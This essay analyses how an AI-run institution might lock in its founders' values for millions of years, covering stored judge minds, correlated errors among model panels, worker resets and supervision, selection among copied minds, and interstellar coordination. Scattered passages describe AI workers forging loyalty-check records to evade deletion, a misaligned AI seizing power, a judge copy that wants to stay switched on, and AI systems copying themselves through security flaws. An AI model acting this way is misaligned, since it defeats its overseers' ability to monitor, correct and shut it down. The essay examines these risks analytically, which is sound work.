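An institution could survive some drift and defection among its agents if it never relied heavily on agents that had had much opportunity to change. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes such a design, in which minds that have barely changed since the founders approved them hold most of the power. These minds watch, test and restart the minds that have to learn a lot about the world. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

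### Founding minds instead of founding texts

The founders start by storing their values as one or more minds. If they can emulate human brains, they might store themselves. Otherwise they could train an AI judge, discuss edge cases with it at length, and leave it detailed records about themselves so that it could work out what they would have thought about other cases. The regime then keeps the judge switched off, because a mind that isn't running can't drift. When a hard question comes up, the regime starts a copy, explains the situation, gets a ruling and switches the copy off.

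Founders with different values could design a judge to embody a compromise between them, then give it the military power to enforce the deal. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a version for two countries that sign a treaty. Each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would take much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its network.

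The regime's other agents could each try to understand the founders' values, or they could aim to do what the judges would want. For complicated values, *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favours relying on the judges. The regime can then put a lot of resources into getting one interpretation right, and an agent that doesn't know what to do will ask the judges. If every part of the regime interpreted the values separately, the parts might disagree and come into conflict.

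Relying on the judges also makes them a single point of failure. The regime could have several groups of judges that settled their disagreements before anyone acted on a ruling. But whoever briefs the judges would still have a lot of influence over their rulings.

### One dilemma from start to finish

Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote. A hundred thousand years later most citizens are software, and 40,000 of them merge into a single mind. Shortly before an election, that mind applies to cast 40,000 votes.

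The application reaches a registrar, an AI that handles routine matters such as changes of address. The registrar has passed thousands of tests on these but none on mergers, so it refers the question to the judges.

The regime starts eleven copies of the stored judge. The judge dates from before anyone could merge minds, so the copies have to learn what a merger is, but they learn only as much about the modern world as they need for this case. Each copy gets a different briefing. Some hear the merged mind's arguments first, some hear its opponents' first, and a few start with how its memory works. Some copies also advise on what the others should hear.

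Seven copies say the merged mind should get one vote, and four say it should get 40,000. All four had learned early on that the merged mind could split up again whenever it liked. The copies agree that the order in which they heard this shouldn't matter, so instead of just accepting the majority's answer, the regime lets all eleven read one another's briefings and argue. Ten of them now favour one vote, because the merged mind makes only one decision.

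A system that knows much less about the case then checks the ruling, using a short, accurate summary. It objects that 39,999 citizens have lost their votes, which the founders never wanted to happen to anyone. The judges reconsider and rule that the merged mind has one vote, but anyone may leave it before an election and vote separately. The checker accepts the revised ruling.

If the judges had kept disagreeing, the regime could have chosen an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it wasn't the best, such as giving the merged mind one vote for now and banning further mergers. Finnveden and colleagues add that a very cautious regime could train weak AI systems to recognize a troublesome argument and keep it from everyone else.

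Finally, the ruling has to reach the registrars. The regime looks for the smallest change that lets a registrar handle mergers, then tests the new version on thousands of simulated applications, including odd ones from minds that share only half their memories. It adopts the new version only if its decisions match those the judges would make.

### What a majority of eleven is worth

Suppose each of the eleven judges has a 1% chance of getting a question wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least six judges are, and the chance of that is

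C(11, 6) × 0.01^6 × 0.99^5 + … ≈ 4.4 × 10^−10,

or about 4 in 10 billion. The omitted terms, for seven or more wrong judges, add less than 1% to the total. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785: if voters are independent and each is equally likely to be right, with a chance above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

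Copies of one judge are not independent. If eleven identical programs receive identical briefings, they will normally give the same answer, so asking all eleven is no more useful than asking one. Varying the briefings helps with mistakes that depend on the briefing, but not with a flaw in the saved mind, because every copy has it.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what happens when something can mislead every juror at once. Adding jurors makes it more likely that the majority will interpret the evidence as well as anyone could, but it can't help if the evidence points the wrong way. Let m be the chance that the evidence is misleading and e the chance that most jurors misinterpret it. The chance of a wrong verdict is then

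m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e.

As the jury grows, e approaches zero and the expression approaches m. The same formula applies to a flaw that all the judges share. If such a flaw misleads them on 1 question in 10,000, adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Number of judges | Chance of a wrong majority if judges are independent | Chance with a shared flaw on 1 question in 10,000 |
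|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 9,970 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

With the shared flaw, the last six judges add almost no reliability. A regime that asked its judges one question per century would ask 10,000 in a million years. Eleven independent judges would have about a 1 in 230,000 chance of getting any of them wrong. Judges with the shared flaw would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and if the regime asked a question every year, they would make about 100 mistakes over the same period. Not every mistake would be fatal, but a regime whose judges shared the flaw would have a reason to ask as few new questions as possible.

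Judges that are copies of a single mind would not be independent even if they were kept apart while they voted, because they share evidence, concepts and ways of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who share any of these make the same mistakes even if they never influence one another.

Today's AI models make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. An answer was correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

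Statisticians can convert such overlaps into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even a million judges would be worth less than 2.6.

A regime could try to use judges that are as different as possible. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. The models made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its value from that of 1.9 independent judges to that of 3.8. But the majority of that mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time,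 compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

A regime that compared its judges two at a time could also badly underestimate how often they would all be wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models a test of 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A statistical model based on how pairs of models erred together predicted only 2.3%.

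Judges might decide more accurately if they discussed a question before voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer about 14% of the time. Discussion might bring out more of those answers, though it could also spread a persuasive mistake.

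Future judges might do much better than these models. A regime with centuries to prepare could look for shared flaws and build judges in deliberately different ways. But all the judges would have to learn the founders' values from the same founders.

Jury theorems also assume that each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The founders may never have had even an implicit view about merged minds, in which case the judges would be making a new rule. That rule might still keep the regime stable, since all its parts would follow it, but it would not preserve the founders' values.

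### Resetting and supervising the workforce

The regime consults its judges rarely, but its registrars, soldiers and engineers work all the time. It restarts them from a tested state as often as their jobs allow, which gives them less time to drift and makes them much easier to test. Suppose a registrar deals with one of 1,000 kinds of case each day. Its first day could go 1,000 ways, its first three days a billion ways, and its first ten days 10^30 ways. The regime could test a registrar on every possible first day, but not on every possible ten-day period.

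Some jobs take too long to learn for frequent resets to work. For these, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that less experienced systems, which have had less chance to drift, should supervise the workers. A supervisor that has read less than an engineer can't judge whether each step is the best one, but it may be able to recognize and stop a step that would shut down the regime's backup sites. The regime can also give several similar workers the same task, compare their results, and keep retesting their motives.

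A supervisor may fail to understand what a much more capable system is doing. The regime might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that human institutions are often quite stable even though the people in them are far from fully committed to the institutions' goals. A regime whose workers mostly shared its goals would be easier to keep stable. But this evidence covers centuries, not millions of years.

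### Drift or learning?

Precautions against unwanted drift can also stop an institution from learning that it was wrong. The checker in the merger case was useful because it knew so little about the modern world, but the same ignorance may lead such a system to object to good decisions.

An accurate summary can make almost anything sound terrible. For example, "Surgeons cut open a sleeping man and stopped his heart" accurately describes some heart operations. To address this problem, Finnveden and colleagues suggest either defining strictly what counts as a faithful summary or making checkers object only when they are extremely sure. But a checker that is very reluctant to object might also let a real betrayal through.

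A procedure that compares each change with the founders' views could count moral progress as drift. Suppose Americans in 1865 could have consulted Madison's ghost, to use MacAskill's comparison, about whether abolishing slavery was faithful to the founders' bargain. Most people today would call abolition moral progress, but the ghost might have said no, since Madison owned slaves and the original Constitution protected slavery.

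### What the design would cost

The computing required would be one of the smaller drawbacks. If eleven judges each spent a year on a question, a regime with a billion AI workers would use about one ninety-millionth of its annual labour. The limits on what the regime could learn would be a far greater drawback.

A regime that wanted to avoid new dilemmas could stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that values that would turn out to be incoherent on reflection could last because nobody was allowed to reflect on them. But it would be hard to ban philosophy and keep technology, because new technology can raise philosophical questions. For example, merging minds would raise the question of what a citizen is. The regime would also need a filter that could recognize dangerous arguments before anyone had made them.

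The institution could go further and halt technological progress and social change, so that its agents had little left to learn. But if it stopped too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Developing space travel and other defences first would be safer, but the institution would then have to survive the riskiest period of change before it could stagnate.

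Resets might also wrong the minds that undergo them. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if an institution used them on human minds. They add that AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If a billion workers restarted every day, the regime would end 365 billion short lives a year, about three times the number of people who have ever lived. It might be possible to design minds that resets didn't harm, but a cruel regime could use resets without checking whether they did harm.

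This problem could also affect stability. If the founders cared about the welfare of all minds, the judges might rule that the regime must stop resetting its workers, or might object to being switched off themselves. The regime would then have to give up some of its protection or overrule the judges it had built to preserve its values.

### Would reflection lead all founders to the same values?

If all institutions that thought hard enough about ethics ended up with the same values, an institution couldn't both reflect freely and be sure of keeping its original values. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that its claim about stabilizing many different values would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

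Such convergence might happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct regardless of what anyone thinks. It might also happen if very different agents all concluded that they should cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do, because each agent's choice is evidence about what the others will choose.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that this is evidence for moral realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* considers explanations for this agreement that don't involve objective moral facts. For example, people might agree because they want to fit in, or because powerful societies spread their customs. Past agreement among humans is also weak evidence about AI minds, which might have very different starting points.

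In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that reflection would lead most people to the values needed for a very good future. If moral realism is true, the correct view might be too alien to motivate anyone. If it is false, people who start from different places have little reason to arrive at the same highly specific values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a more plausible route to such a future is for some people to converge on those values and then bargain with everyone else.

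These doubts are mostly about whether reflection would lead people to the right values, but a regime's original values could change even if it led everyone to the wrong ones. The regime could test whether reflection leads people to the same values by restarting founders who had disagreed, letting them reflect separately for a thousand years, and comparing the results. Continued disagreement would be evidence against convergence. If the founders agreed, they might have found a moral truth, or they might just share the same human biases.

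### Allowing only endorsed change

Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few kinds of change it endorses, such as change through democratic voting or moral reflection. Its judges and supervisors would protect elections from fraud and coups, but voters could still change policies.

An amendable regime handles the example of slavery better than a rigid one, which would have to rely on its founders having been right. The US founders included a procedure for amending the Constitution, and Americans used it to abolish slavery in 1865, though only after a civil war. An amendable regime could correct its founders' mistakes in the same way, and it wouldn't have to forbid new ideas.

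An elected regime could also end if voters abolished elections. Suppose it holds an election every ten years. For it to have even odds of lasting a million years, the chance that voters abolish elections would have to be below about 7 in a million each time. The founders could forbid voters to abolish elections, but that would make part of the regime rigid, and its judges would have to decide which reforms counted as abolition.

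Elections could also continue without allowing real change. If most voters were AI systems, whoever designed them could decide the results. Existing voters might modify their own minds so that they could never doubt their party or religion. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who form their own views, much as the physicist Max Planck thought that science advances when older scientists die. An amendable regime would therefore have to protect its voters' independence.

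A rigid regime seems more likely to keep its founding values because it has fewer ways to change them, but it isn't clear that the regime would last longer as an institution. If it banned the inquiry that could reveal a serious mistake, the mistake might go uncorrected and eventually destroy the regime.

### If a misaligned AI founded the regime

Much of the design could still work after a takeover by misaligned AI, though Finnveden and colleagues leave open what would happen in that case. The AI could save a copy of itself when it seized power, protect the copy with error correction, and restart it later to judge what its successors were doing. Unlike human founders, it wouldn't have to explain its values to a judge first. It could also give several copies different briefings, reset its workers, and test new versions before promoting them.

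An AI that took over in a hurry might have trouble with the steps that need a trustworthy starting point. Human founders could examine and test their judge for years before giving it any power. The AI might save a mind whose goals were muddled or inconsistent, and its eleven copies could agree while sharing the same confusion. If the AI valued its own survival above all, a restarted copy might want to stay switched on instead of giving its ruling and shutting down.

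The design also assumes that the regime can build new agents with the goals it intends. An AI that never learned how to do this would have to run its regime with copies of itself. If several AI systems with different goals seized power together, they would have no single original to consult. They would first have to agree on a compromise and build a judge to enforce it, and each would need a way to verify that the judge wasn't secretly loyal to one of the others.

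## Would natural selection among copied minds break it apart?

A regime that ran on billions of copied minds would keep making new ones. If some kinds of mind left more copies than others, they could gradually take over the workforce, even if no mind planned a rebellion and the founders' saved judges stayed unchanged.

### What selection needs

Natural selection happens in any population whose members differ from one another, pass on those differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. This applies to software as well as to living things.

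In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) turn these conditions into a test for AI systems, which they sum up as "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would ask whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, and whether it can rewrite or combine them. The assessor would also ask whether anything, such as benchmark scores or sales, rewards some versions over others, and whether the system can reach outside computers.

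A singleton's workforce of copied minds could easily start to evolve. If the regime ran 1,000 copies of a trained engineer, they would all inherit its skills and any change in its values. Animals don't inherit their parents' learning this way. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of acquired improvements "Lamarckian" and distinguishes it from Darwinian evolution and from evolution that agents direct themselves. Copied minds could evolve in all three ways. Error correction would stop random changes but not learned ones.

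### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose a regime has room for a billion workers. Each worker copies itself once a day and spends about a minute and a half on a loyalty check. One worker learns to skip the check, which gives it 0.1% more time and lets it make 0.1% more copies. Its copies inherit this behavior.

If p is the variant's share of the population, each generation multiplies the ratio p/(1 − p) by 1.001. The ratio starts at about one in a billion and reaches 1 when the variant makes up half the population. The number of generations this takes is

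ln(1,000,000,000) / ln(1.001) ≈ 20,700,

or about 57 years at one generation a day. For the first 44 years, the variant makes up less than 1% of the population. It then needs only 13 more years to reach half, and another 19 to reach 99.9%.

Over a million years, far smaller advantages would matter. A variant with an advantage of one part in 10 million per generation would make up half the population in about 570,000 years.

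The calculation leaves out luck. The variant starts as a single worker in a billion, and an accident could easily delete it before it spreads. If the number of copies each worker leaves varies at random, a lone variant with a 0.1% advantage has only about a 1 in 500 chance of establishing itself. But if thousands of workers independently found the same trick, the regime could not rely on luck to eliminate them all.

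### How a ruler could stop it

A ruler could try to prevent variation. Suppose it succeeded so well that a variant with a 0.1% advantage arose only once in a thousand years. About 1 in 500 such variants would spread, so the average wait for one that did would be 500,000 years. Variation would be hard to suppress this well in jobs that require a lot of learning.

Controlling who gets copied would work better. If every new worker came from the same saved original, a worker that skipped its loyalty check would leave no descendants, however much time it saved. But the regime would lose whatever its workers had learned. Updating the original from the most productive workers would bring selection back.

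The ruler could also look for variants and delete them. It wouldn't have to find them all, because a variant declines as long as the ruler deletes its copies faster than its advantage lets them multiply.

| What the ruler does | What happens to the variant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Reaches half the population in 57 years |
| Lets workers copy themselves monthly instead of daily | Reaches half in about 1,700 years |
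| Deletes 0.05% of variant workers each day | Reaches half in about 114 years |
| Deletes 0.2% of variant workers each day | Its share halves about every two years |
| Makes every copy from one saved original | Leaves no descendants |

*Ems Evolve* (2017), an essay on evolution among emulated minds ("ems"), considers whether a society could wait until unwanted variants made up 1% of the population before suppressing them. In its example, the society's ruler would then have 13 years to act. If the variants had a larger advantage, 10% per generation, the ruler would have about 48 days. According to the essay, changes to existing ems would probably bring only small gains in efficiency, which would leave plenty of time to react.

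However, deleting variants also favors those that can evade deletion. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics for the same reason. In the example, a worker that skipped its loyalty check and forged the record would keep its full 0.1% advantage, and its descendants could still take over in 57 years.

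### Breeding minds

AI companies today mostly decide for themselves which models to copy and which to retire. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich reply that people can select AI systems for obedience and lack of aggression, so even ruthless competition between companies might not produce selfish machines.

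The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they point out that animal breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. But AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them and escape.

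In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry responds that AI is still further from uncontrolled evolution than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

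Both sides agree that AI systems which reproduced without supervision would be dangerous. They disagree mainly about how soon that could happen, which matters less for a regime meant to last a million years. A singleton would have one large advantage over today's companies. It would have no competitors, so it could stop breeding its workers for intelligence once they were good enough. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. A singleton could centralize that control more easily than rival companies could, but in an AI singleton, humans might not hold it.

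Selection could also make a workforce more loyal, as in Shulman's superorganisms. But this requires groups that compete with one another, and a ruler that allowed such groups might create its own rivals.

### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

Copied minds could lose what their founders valued without becoming less intelligent or productive. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways this could happen to a whole civilization.

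In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, people have uploaded their minds to computers and can rent mental skills from one another. *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes Bostrom's example of someone who sees no need to know arithmetic. They could rent an arithmetic program to do the accounts, then outsource language, planning and eventually almost everything else. Each step makes the person more competitive. The result could be a thriving economy made up entirely of programs that aren't conscious, with nobody left to enjoy it.

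*Ems Evolve* explains why people might go along with this. Suppose someone can give up a millionth of what they care about in exchange for twice as much of the rest. Each such trade looks excellent, but after enough of them very little of the original person is left.

Minds stay conscious in the "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, but those that spend time on play, art or friendship earn less and leave fewer copies. Bostrom suggests that music, dancing and humour may have helped our ancestors to reproduce because they showed off abilities that were hard to fake. Software minds could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them, so they might gain nothing from such displays. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book, makes the general point that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances.

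*Ems Evolve* treats this scenario as a smaller concern because designers could make minds that enjoy their work. Its main concern is that even the tiny amount of resources needed to store the instructions for valuing fun could add up over many cycles of reproduction.

Bostrom also distinguishes two senses in which such minds could be "outcompeted". They could die out, or they could survive in the same numbers while becoming a negligible share of a growing population. For example, a million fun-loving minds might keep their own planet forever while hard-working minds settled the rest of the galaxy. Secure property rights could prevent the minds from dying out, but wouldn't stop their share from shrinking. A shrinking share could also end a singleton, since loyal minds that made up only a billionth of the population might no longer be able to rule the rest.

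Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. People could prevent the competitive variants from ever arising, but some people alive today might choose to become such minds. Or they could change the "fitness function", which determines how many offspring each type leaves. For example, a government could tax minds that gave up consciousness or leisure and subsidize those that kept them.

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could make the second remedy work. If one country taxed its most competitive minds, they would flourish somewhere else and eventually outgrow that country. The policy would have to apply everywhere competitors could live and stay in force for as long as they could arise.

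This is a good argument that controlling evolution would require a singleton, but it doesn't show that a singleton could succeed. The tax office would employ copied minds too. If the more lenient tax collectors were copied more often, the policy would gradually weaken.

### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers a wider range of remedies. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a possible precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land.

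Any of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
- Independent powers could coordinate well enough to enforce such bans themselves.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and still survive.

Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands benefited from the last of these, because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

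If competition wins whenever all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 12.5%. To get it below 1%, each would need less than about a 22% chance of failing, on average. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but uses the formula to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility.

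An AI singleton would satisfy the first condition, but Assadi points out that a world government might break up. Even a million years of rule would be a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth can no longer support life. After a breakup, the government's successors would need to meet one of the other two conditions.

Coordination could be difficult even for very capable AI systems, because they would have to trust one another's software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote nuclear weapons inspection code that looked sound but was secretly designed to give false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A singleton that inspected its workers' code would have to catch tricks like this.

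Assadi also gives a reason to worry about selection after technological maturity. When technology changes quickly, a practice that gives an advantage in one century may be useless in the next, so selection has little time to spread it. If technology stopped changing, a practice could stay advantageous for millions of years. Technological maturity would spare a regime from disruptive inventions, but it would also give minds with a tiny reproductive advantage time to take over.

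### The race for the stars

Selection might be strongest among colonists competing to settle space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a wave of colonization that spreads between "oases", which are places with resources, such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. The colonies are independent and vary in what they want, and whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it.

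Let R be the resources a colony has available for making seeds when it launches them, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The average number of seeds that arrive is then

G = R / (C × A).

Suppose a colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and 1 in 100 survives, so G, the average number of surviving descendants, is 10. A rival colony could launch earlier, when it had the resources for only 100 seeds. It would leave one surviving descendant on average, but that descendant would be ahead of the others. As long as G is above 1, some colony can give up descendants for speed and pull ahead. Eventually the frontier is occupied by colonists that travel as fast as they can while keeping G at 1.

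In this model, colonists use up huge resources just to stay in front. If a seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving a journey, a colony has to launch a trillion seeds to get one through. A million seeds that could penetrate twice as far would do equally well, as would a thousand that could penetrate four times as far. Colonies would therefore put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher.

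Hanson assumes that colonies are free to choose their own strategies, which a singleton would try to prevent. The model is most relevant if the singleton loses contact with its colonies or lets independent groups leave.

Even then, a colony might not have to abandon its values to keep pace. Assadi credits Shulman with the first version of this argument, in 2012. Colonists who want to build happy societies can travel as fast as colonists who care only about expanding, and start building once there is nothing left to claim. Their seeds would need to carry extra instructions, but these would be a tiny part of the data and equipment on board. If the instructions slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, the colonists would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years, which would matter far less than accidents along the way.

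Shulman's argument works well against selection for faster travel. It also requires colonists to stay patient for billions of years, though error correction could preserve their instructions. When they stopped to build, they would need to be able to defend what they had.

Participants in a recent forum exchange disagreed about how much such a race would waste. One proposed a simple model in which two players each own half of a galaxy and spend part of it competing for a second one. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. At equilibrium, each player spends half of what it started with, and they split the second galaxy evenly. They could have reached the same split by agreeing to spend almost nothing.

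Others doubted that using more resources would achieve much. A probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross 100,000 light years about 900 years sooner than one travelling at 99%, saving less than 1% of the journey time, but it would need about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy. Raising its speed to 99.99% would more than triple the energy again and save only another 90 years. But a competitor could still use its resources to build more probes or warships.

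One participant noted that Hanson never estimates what fraction of all resources the race would consume, and that it could be less than a millionth. This person put the chance that uncoordinated settlers would waste most of a galaxy's resources at around 30%, and thought probes could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops. If so, selection would have little effect within a galaxy, because a small advantage needs thousands of generations to spread. Settling distant galaxies might take more hops and give selection more time.

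### Competitors that nobody can bargain with

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that all the participants in a wasteful race might prefer to slow down. They could do so by making an agreement and finding a way to enforce it.

Carlsmith describes "locusts", agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Shulman's argument would fail here, because a civilization that wanted to live in the galaxy couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for. An agreement to waste less wouldn't help either, because the locust doesn't mind the waste.

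Good values could be a handicap in other ways. Agents that refuse to lie or exploit others have fewer strategies available, and agents that care about humans have to protect them. Agents that don't mind if their values change don't have to spend resources preventing it. The worker that skipped its loyalty check had this last advantage, so a singleton's own workforce could produce something like a locust.

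Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. But such control could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A world full of locusts might also be less bleak than it sounds, since they would need to be intelligent, and intelligent agents might be conscious. Carlsmith still thinks people shouldn't simply allow unrestrained competition, because it could plausibly be really bad.

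### Does a lone ruler escape selection?

The 2026 forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a singleton would face selection pressure even without rivals, because it would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. According to the post, these tasks reward intelligence, so a singleton devoted to a simple goal such as making paperclips would be under pressure to care about intelligence itself.

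In a later discussion, the post's author argued that a lone ruler must keep becoming more intelligent, or it will stagnate and break up, and its parts will start competing. The author's examples included Rome and the British Empire, which are weak evidence about a singleton because both had foreign rivals.

The argument also conflates the pressure on a lone ruler to survive with selection among several rulers. A lone ruler has to be competent enough to survive, but it could value intelligence only as a means of making paperclips. Selection would favour a ruler that valued intelligence for its own sake only if there were several rulers and that kind lasted longer or left more copies. If a lone ruler fails, there is no better ruler to replace it unless its own parts have already become competitors.

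*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an older forum post, predicts that a lone AI would fragment into several competing ones. It compares giving an AI a fixed goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since a tiny disturbance will eventually knock it over. But a machine that keeps correcting the pencil's tilt can hold it upright for as long as the machine works. A regime that restarts its workers from a saved original similarly corrects their drift.

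Banning uncontrolled copying might not be enough, though. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses computer simulations to argue that selection can act on things that never reproduce, because some of them last longer than others. Suppose a regime has 500 offices that are easy to close and 500 that resist closure. Each year it closes 1% of the remaining offices in the first group and 0.1% of those in the second, and it never opens new ones. After 500 years, about 3 offices would remain in the first group and about 300 in the second. Nearly all the survivors would be offices that resist closure, even though none had ever copied itself.

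This kind of selection is weaker than selection through copying. It can act only on differences that already exist, unless the surviving offices keep changing. A ruler could prevent it by replacing every office after a fixed term with a new one built from the original plans.

The ruler would have to know what to watch, however. Carlsmith points out that selection can happen at many levels at once and asks whether a ruler would need to shut all of it down. Even if every mind came from the same original, departments could compete for budgets, and a working method that made one office look successful could spread to others whether or not it served the regime's goals. To stop this, the regime would have to check what its offices achieved, but the inspectors' own methods could spread in the same way.

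## Could one order hold together across interstellar distances?

No signal travels faster than light, so a ruler of many star systems might learn about a problem years or millennia after it began, and any force it sent would arrive later still. On Earth, a ruler could inspect a suspect office the same day and replace its staff the next.

### What a ruler could decide from far away

Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and about four hours to reach Neptune. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a question and its answer would take about 8.5 years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an exchange between opposite edges would take roughly 200,000 years. Some galaxies are past the cosmic horizon, the distance beyond which the accelerating expansion of the universe makes contact permanently impossible.

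| Location of the colony | Time for a question and answer | What the centre could still decide | What the colony would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | Laws, budgets, appointments, most police work | How to stop a coup or accident already under way |
| Neptune | About 8 hours | Laws, budgets, appointments | All emergencies |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | Constitutional changes, new technical designs, slow court appeals | Policing, defence, budgets, appointments |
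| Opposite edge of the Milky Way | 200,000 years | Very rare constitutional changes | Almost everything |
| Beyond the cosmic horizon | Never | Nothing | Everything |

A government can survive communication delays of a few years. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than 300 years, even though an exchange of letters between Madrid and Manila could take two years or more. But Spain could send soldiers, and Manila depended on silver from Mexico. A star system with factories that could build more factories might not depend on supplies from any other system.

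Elections would be very hard to hold across a galaxy. A proposal would take 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the returning votes and the announcement of the result would each take as long, so a galactic government could hold only about three votes in a million years. Colonies could still hold local elections, but the rules binding all of them would have to stay almost fixed, even if the founders had wanted a constitution that people could amend.

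Sandberg (2018) warns in *Space races* that coordination becomes impossible to enforce over large distances. Settlers who had bad ground rules, or none, when they lost contact could waste a great deal. A ruler would therefore have to decide, before its ships left, such things as who owns an unclaimed star and what colonies may not build.

### Agreement without communication

Colonies that can't talk to each other might still behave alike. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if each expedition has stable values, its colony could stay true to the original order at any distance. Colonies might come to apply those values differently, but they could carry a fixed procedure for settling such differences if they met.

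Suppose two expeditions leave Earth by different routes, and 50,000 years later both claim the same star. Each has a sealed copy of the founders' judge, the stored mind that knows their values. The colonies first compare their copies bit by bit. If the copies match, it is very unlikely that either side has tampered with its own. They then start several copies, show them both colonies' records, and accept the majority's ruling, so neither colony has to trust the other's leaders.

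Even a very small ship could carry the judges as stored minds. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate in *Eternity in six hours* that storing a human brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. One gram of storage as dense as DNA could hold about a million such minds.

A ruler wouldn't have to decide everything before launch. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests that a small spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that build an industry and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. Radio signals travel faster than any ship. If a ship leaves for a galaxy a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light, the ruler could spend 10 million years deciding what instructions to send and they would still arrive before the ship, ignoring the expansion of space. For a trip across the Milky Way, the ruler would have about 1,000 years to decide.

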